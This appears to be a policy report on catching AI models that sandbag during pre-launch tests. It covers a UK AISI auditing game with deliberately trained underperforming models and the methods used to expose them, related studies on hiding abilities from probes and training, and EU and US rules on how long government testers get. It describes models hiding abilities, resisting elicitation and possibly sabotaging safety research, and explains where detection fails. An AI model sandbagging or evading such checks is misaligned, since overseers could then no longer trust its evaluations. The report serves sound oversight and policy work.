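The blue team had the models' full weights (the numbers that make up a model), records of their test runs, and a small model that it knew to be honest. The team could change any prompt, but it could not compare the five models with one another or try to identify the public models they came from. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, capture-the-flag challenges and tic-tac-toe.

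In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, the same as four people working for a week, and could not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them. The team could prepare its methods before the first phase, much as AISI does before a real testing window. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was really doing | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
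|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on capture-the-flag challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Performing honestly | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Performing honestly | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Performing honestly | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two after the second. Calling every model honest would have been right about three, but would have missed both sandbaggers. After the first phase, the team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct answer in that phase, about Oak, was partly luck, because the team was more suspicious of Oak's reasoning score, which was honest, than of Oak's capture-the-flag score.

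The estimates probably overstate how sure the team was. To win, the team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model no more than 50%, which encouraged extreme answers.

### Reading outputs and prompting

Taylor and colleagues studied ten methods, some of them only after the game. Three used only the models' outputs. The blue team read transcripts by hand and with AI tools, looking for mistakes that seemed deliberate. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. It noticed that Oak repeatedly failed to use its tools, but the honest reference model sometimes did the same.

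Transcript reading also produced many false alarms. An AI tool reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, an honest model. Yew appeared to be a larger model but was a copy of the small reference model, so the team became suspicious when it did no better than a small model would. Government testers could make the same mistake if they expect a new model to beat its predecessor and it doesn't.

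The team also tried a range of prompts to see whether any raised a model's scores. One raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by eight points, which was a useful clue. But honest models often gained as much or more, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar gained less than Yew. Attempts to get the models to incriminate themselves also failed, because the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the honest models.

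These methods had worked better in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. Reading transcripts is therefore still worthwhile, but finding nothing suspicious in them does little to rule out skilful sandbagging.

### Examining internal activity

Four methods examined the models' internal activity. For one of these, the blue team used deception probes, which are simple classifiers trained to use that activity to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and more consistently so than any other model's. The team could have caught Cedar in the first phase if it had trusted the probes.

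The team had reasons to doubt the probes' results. Harmless habits of phrasing set off the probes on Baobab, and the probes did not work properly on Oak. Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. The researchers later used a larger sample, and the false alarm disappeared.

The researchers tried the other three methods only after the game, when they knew the answers, so their results are weaker evidence of what a real team would find:

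- Probes trained specifically on sandbagging picked out Cedar on some tests but missed Oak.
- Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt whatever is holding it back. On average, the best score under noise was 1.09 times the normal score where models were sandbagging and 1.04 times where they were not. The gap was too small and inconsistent to rely on.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, found features linked to errors and refusals in both sandbaggers. But the most active feature in the original, honest version of the same model also concerned refusal.

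### Further training

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct solution to a problem from the test itself. This restored both sandbaggers' full performance on every test where they had been underperforming. The blue team used this method to identify Cedar as a sandbagger but ran out of time before trying it on the capture-the-flag challenges. When the researchers tried it on them after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

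Training on a different test was less reliable. It worked on Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. Training on one science solution raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Oak's capture-the-flag score did not change after training on reasoning or coding, and the team wrongly took this as a sign that Oak was honest. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise the sandbaggers' scores.

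Training on the test itself can also raise an honest model's score. Baobab gained 10 points in science, so the team continued to suspect it. Suppose that 5% of models sandbag on a test, and that training produces a large gain in 95% of those models and in 20% of honest ones. Then only about one in five models with a large gain would be sandbagging.

A launch decision may not depend on knowing which models are hiding abilities. If a model can break into a company network after seeing one example, its developer should plan for that ability whether the model hid it or the testers failed to bring it out. But detection still matters. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

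The gain from training is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its capture-the-flag score by only 13 points, far less than training did, so training probably also taught it something new. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

### What testers could use before a launch

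The blue team had about 32 person-hours per model in the first phase. That is close to what a small government team could spend on one risk area in a week, but the blue team had far better access and no other work. The table lists the access each method needs and the time it takes for one model. Taylor and colleagues do not time the methods separately, so the times are rough estimates, which assume that testers have already prepared their tools.

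| Method | Access needed | Likely time | Do AISI and CAISI get this access before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs, preferably with full reasoning | One to three days | Outputs, yes; full reasoning, not always |
| Prompting for higher scores | Outputs | Several days, since each prompt needs its own runs | Yes |
| Seeking admissions | Outputs | Hours | Yes, for ordinary conversation |
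| Deception or sandbagging probes | Internal activity | One or two days, plus time to check them | No public sign of it |
| Adding noise | Ability to alter the weights | Several days, because it takes many runs | No public sign of it |
| Sparse autoencoders | Large amounts of internal activity | Days if one already exists, otherwise probably weeks | No public sign of it |
| Training on the test itself | Training access and a correct solution | One or two days per test | AISI has asked for training access, but there is no public sign that it gets it |
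| Training on a different test | Training access and a correct solution | Little extra after the first training run | As above |
| Training against refusals | Training access | One or two days | As above, though developers sometimes supply versions with fewer refusals |

The methods that government testers can be sure of having are therefore the ones that did worst in the game. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators are also often limited to querying a model and reading its outputs, and have days rather than weeks to do so.

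Developers have security reasons to withhold deeper access, which can expose details of a model's design or help someone misuse it. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by giving testers some of these tools through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. A developer could also train the model on the testers' examples and let them test the result, but the testers would have to trust that the developer had done the training properly.

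A team that can train the model but has little time should probably write correct solutions in advance and start with the tests for the most serious dangers. If training on one test makes no difference, the team should not clear the model on another test for that reason, as the blue team mistakenly did with Oak. For some dangerous tasks, though, nobody has a correct solution to show the model. AISI also warns that this kind of training may not work for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer.

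### Whether artificial sandbagging resembles the real thing

The red team trained its models to sandbag, and a model that came to sandbag on its own might behave differently. Taylor and Bloom accept this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They argue that their models may have been unrealistically hard to detect because they did not have to think about when or how to underperform. A model that sandbagged on its own probably would, and testers might see this in its written reasoning. But their models may also have been unrealistically easy to restore to full performance, since a model that sandbagged on its own might adapt to resist. The game also had too few models, and only one blue team, to show how often any method would work.

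Later research gives some support to the idea that real cases would be easier to spot. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts to push models to underperform. The models' reasoning included explicit intentions to sandbag, but on coding tasks they still wrote correct code.

Probes look less promising. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were meant to hide. The AISI team therefore built 13 models whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, including some that underperformed in mathematics. It then asked the models about their behaviour and tested four ways of detecting their lies.

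Cooney and colleagues scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.50. Three detectors used a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to different answers. They scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had merely been told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the new models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. The other detectors remained unreliable on more realistic models.

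The evidence is mixed on whether training can recover hidden abilities. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back on biology and coding tasks, then tried to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successes. This failed on the models trained most strongly to hold back, because they produced too few successes to reward. Training on correct examples restored full performance within about 100 steps, even when the coding examples came from a smaller model. That is encouraging for testers who have no stronger model to supply solutions.

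*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an alternative that works on a model's internal activity. It needs about 40 paired examples of the model sandbagging and behaving honestly, which testers may struggle to get when they don't know what makes the model hold back.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to AISI's result on training. The researchers built a model that withheld hard-to-find security flaws in code and compared it with a password-protected model like those in AISI's game. The table shows how many of the hard flaws each model reported.

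| What testers did | Password-protected model | Finke and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 0.7% | 0% |
| Prompted it over ten rounds | 39% | 0% |
| Trained it briefly on a weaker model's answers | 61% | 8% |

The original model, before any training to hide flaws, found 71% of them. Longer training overcame the new model's resistance. Finke and colleagues also knew in advance which methods they would test it against, and they did not try AISI's method of training on a single correct solution. Still, the comparison suggests that success with password-protected models is a poor guide to how well brief training would work on a more resistant model.

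The new model's private reasoning also mentioned the flaws about as often as the original's did, so a tester who could read it would have caught the model hiding its ability. Finke and colleagues expect future models to be able to do such reasoning without writing it down.

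## EU and US rules on how long testers get and what they look at first

In AISI's auditing game, further training was the best way to expose hidden abilities, but it takes time and access that government testers rarely get before a launch. The European Union and the United States have both written rules on early access to new models, the EU's mostly about how long testers should have and the US's mostly about which danger they should look at first.

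The table compares the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The text used for the Code is from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of access | At least 20 business days, as an example of what suits most tests | Up to 30 days |
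| Who gets access | The developer's own testers and independent outside evaluators | The federal government |
| Deadline for testing | Before the model goes on the EU market | Before other "trusted partners" get the model |
| Risk areas | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | Cyber ability alone decides which models qualify |
| Legal force | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with binding law | Voluntary |

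The two periods are almost the same length, since 20 business days take four weeks, but the EU figure is a suggested minimum and the US figure is a maximum. A developer could give a US team two days with a model and still be within the order's terms.

### What the EU Code says about time

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, is binding. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Those that don't sign have to show this some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on testing. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

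Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyze the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, the appendix says "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most risks and methods.

Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code requires 20 business days for most evaluations, but the actual wording is weaker. A developer could argue that a week is enough for a question set that testers have run many times, and testers could argue that a new kind of experiment needs two months. However, a developer that offered three days for every test would struggle to reconcile that with the Code.

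The appendix also says evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. A separate appendix on elicitation says testers must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about. Four weeks of testing with access only to the model's ordinary outputs could therefore still fall short of the Code.

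### Whether the EU rule covers government testers

The time standard in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the developer's own evaluation teams and to "independent external evaluators", whom the developer must normally also bring in. The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organization that does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and that reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. AISI and CAISI could probably meet that definition, although the Code's rules on time do not mention government testers. The Code mentions the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, only as a possible source of information about risks.

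Even if AISI qualifies, the developer chooses its evaluators. It could appoint a private firm, give that firm four weeks, and treat AISI's three days as an extra that the Code does not cover. AISI would have the best claim to 20 business days if the developer relied on it as the outside evaluator for a particular risk. AISI's sensitive questions would then also have some protection, because developers may not store or analyze an outside evaluator's test inputs without permission.

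The European Commission may still settle some of this. It wrote in a call for workshop participants that its AI Office was working with experts to develop requirements for the independence and qualifications of external evaluators.

The short windows in the Claude tests show that signing the Code has not guaranteed government testers four weeks. They don't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because AISI and CAISI may not have been its evaluators under the Code, and the 20 days are only an example.

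A developer can also skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The exemption also requires that the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no difference between the models that is likely to add materially to the risk.

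This exemption has the same weakness as the trigger in AISI's 2024 plan, because a light benchmark with a low token cap can miss an improvement. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods and a wide safety margin, which should help. But the developer judges first, and if it wrongly concludes that the model is no more dangerous, the outside evaluators who might have caught the mistake never get access.

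The other exemption is for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and take the missing evidence into account when they judge the risk.

### The Commission's own power to test

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the two legal grounds for doing so. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

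Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But neither ground for an evaluation automatically gives it every new model to test, and the steps before an evaluation take time. If the AI Office learned of a worrying model a week before launch, the model would probably be public before the evaluation finished. The power seems better suited to investigating a known problem than to routine testing before launch.

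Once an evaluation begins, the Commission has much more leverage than AISI or CAISI. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, including for refusing a request for information.

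The procedural rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the European Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means and conditions, including a time limit. The decision may also set minimum connection speeds, which could save a lot of time on tests with large token budgets.

The Commission would still have to choose what to test. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. An even split across the Code's four risk areas would put nine people on each, and some of them presumably do other work. The Code's drafters had supported a safety unit of 100.

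### What the US order puts first

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

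The trusted partners are organizations such as critical infrastructure companies, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If they get the model several weeks before the public does, government testers could have longer than the order's 30 days to produce findings that affect the public launch.

In August, an official said the framework for carrying this out was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a framework for testing models' hacking ability. The plan was to exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. If "open" means that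 anyone can download them, the exemption would cover some of the models that most need testing before release, because a developer can't take them back afterward.

The order lets developers ask for a decision while a model is still in development. Asking early leaves more of the 30 days for testing, but an early version may fall below a threshold that the final one would exceed. Similarly, only the later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's "Cooling Tower" range.

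Elicitation matters here too, since the same model could fall on either side of the NSA's threshold depending on the token cap. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training models to pass or fail it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA tries hard enough to elicit models' full capabilities.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. It acknowledges that this would add time but considers the delay manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. The delay would do the least harm if the assessors checked the benchmark in advance,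 so that they would not have to review every model against a deadline.

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The government can evidently pressure developers in other ways, even though testing under the order is voluntary.

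### Models that are dangerous in other ways

A cyber-only entry test works well for other dangers if the models that are best at hacking are also the most dangerous in other areas. There is some reason to expect this, because AISI attributes better hacking to general progress, which probably also helps a model run biology software or act without supervision.

But a threshold based on cyber ability can miss many models that are strong in biology, even if the two abilities are closely linked. If each ability followed a bell curve and the correlation between them were 0.8, a threshold that selected the top 10% of models in cyber would catch only about 56% of the top 10% in biology. Lowering the threshold to include the top 30% in cyber would catch about 90%, but the government would have three times as many models to examine. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the government knows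 where the NSA has set the threshold.

Models with uneven abilities are the most likely to be missed. A company might train a model mainly on biological data, or weaken a general model's hacking skills to make it safer to sell. Either model could give useful help with a biological weapon while scoring poorly on the NSA's benchmark. A model could also deliberately underperform on the benchmark, as Oak did on capture-the-flag challenges in the auditing game.

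A cyber threshold is an even poorer guide to a model's propensities. A model too weak at hacking to be covered could still sabotage its developer's safety research, because subtly sabotaging training data takes different skills from breaking into a network.

Once a model is covered, the order does not limit the government to cyber tests, so officials could also use the 30 days to test biology. But the order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Unless someone reserves time for biology, the leading agencies will probably spend most of the window on cyber.

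### How CAISI's agreements fill part of the gap

CAISI has separate access to new models through agreements with developers. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before and after release, according to NIST. These built on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated. The announcement refers to national security risks in general and sets no cyber threshold for which models can be tested. CAISI can therefore test a model for biological risks even if the NSA would not class it as covered, as long as the developer cooperates.

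The agreements also allow testing in classified environments with experts from across government, which is particularly useful in biology. CAISI's testing under voluntary arrangements has already gone beyond cyber to include a biology test of GPT-5.5.

But the announcement sets no minimum window, so a developer could give the NSA 30 days for cyber testing and CAISI one week for biology. CAISI's focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks also leaves out most loss-of-control testing, which AISI has done more of in public. A model that AISI doesn't test before launch may therefore get no government test for sabotage of safety research.

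### When one government goes first

Kelly reported that in September 2026 AISI went 17 days without access after the White House asked for US testing to come first. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, so a White House request could explain that decision only if there had been an earlier one.

When two governments test a model one after the other, the second can have less time even if the developer gives a long access period. If a developer opens access 28 days before launch and the first government takes 17 days, the second has 11 days left. If the first takes all 28, the second has no time to test unless the developer delays the launch.

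The order could produce the same sequence without a special request. It gives the US government access before "other trusted partners" and has officials help choose those partners. If the administration counted AISI as a trusted partner, AISI would have to wait until the US period ended. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order contains no public criteria for who qualifies.

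Testing in sequence may be more secure, because fewer people have access to a dangerous model before its first review. The second team could also save time by building on the first team's results. But the first team would have to share those results, which may be difficult if they come from a classified benchmark. In 2024, AISI and CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in parallel, so neither team had to wait for the other.

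### The argument over longer windows

Charnock and colleagues describe one to three weeks as a short window. In that time, evaluators can use public benchmarks, basic prompting and existing red-teaming methods to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of a model's abilities. They usually can't design new methods, build a scaffold for the particular model or repeat tests that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do more of this and run tests often enough to get reliable statistics.

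Doubling the window more than doubles the time left for testing, because connecting to the model, checking the results and writing the report take the same amount of work in any window. The table uses the invented team from earlier, which has four testers and needs eight person-days for those tasks.

| Working days | Person-days in total | Left for testing | For each of four risk areas |
|---|---|---|---|
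| 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| 15 | 60 | 52 | 13 |
| 20 | 80 | 72 | 18 |

Extending the window from five days to 20 makes it four times as long, but gives the team six times as much time for testing if setup and reporting take no longer. Even if that work doubled, the team would have more than five times as much testing time. Four weeks is enough for the first two tiers of AISI's 2024 plan, even if both take as long as the plan's highest estimates. It would not leave time for full expert red-teaming afterward, let alone an eight-week laboratory trial.

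Developers have reasons to prefer short windows. Charnock and colleagues list the staff time needed to oversee outside evaluators, the possible delay to a release, and the risk that the model will change so much during testing that the results no longer apply.

Some of the staff time can be saved. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, and that both sides use common standards to spend less time negotiating terms. A government tester that tests each of a developer's major models could also agree on security rules and technical access once, then reuse those terms.

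Delay is harder to avoid. If a developer holds back a finished model for four weeks so that outsiders can test it, customers have to wait and a competitor may launch first. The wait could also affect safety if the model has strong cyber skills. Under the US order, trusted partners get the model only after the government's period ends, so each extra day of government testing can leave them one day less to repair their systems before the public launch. A developer can avoid most of the delay by giving testers access during training, but they will then be testing an unfinished version.

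A four-week window that ends at launch includes the same final week as a one-week window, so testers can still repeat their most important tests on the final model. Changing snapshots are therefore a weaker argument for a short window than they first appear. The longer window would leave testers worse off only if the developer never gave them the final version, or if they had to repeat so many tests that they ran out of time. The Code allows developers to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

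Charnock and colleagues also argue that decisions about time and access affect each other. A team with a week may get little from tools that take two weeks to set up. They propose three levels of access:

- ordinary queries and basic information, for minor updates or low-risk models;
- limited access to internals and the ability to train the model, for models with significant jumps in ability;
- full access to internals and detailed information, for the largest jumps or when a launch decision depends on the results.

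This would direct the deepest testing to the models that seem to need it most. But the developer will usually have to estimate the jump before outside testers arrive, relying on its own light tests. If it underestimates its model, it would give those testers too little access to correct the error.

There are strong reasons, based on how testing works, to give testers longer windows, but there is little direct measurement of the benefit. Charnock and colleagues support longer windows with examples and earlier research, but do not measure how many more dangers testers find in the fourth week than in the first. The auditing game doesn't isolate the effect of time either, because the blue team got both more time and training access. AISI and CAISI could start to measure the effect by recording the day of each important finding.
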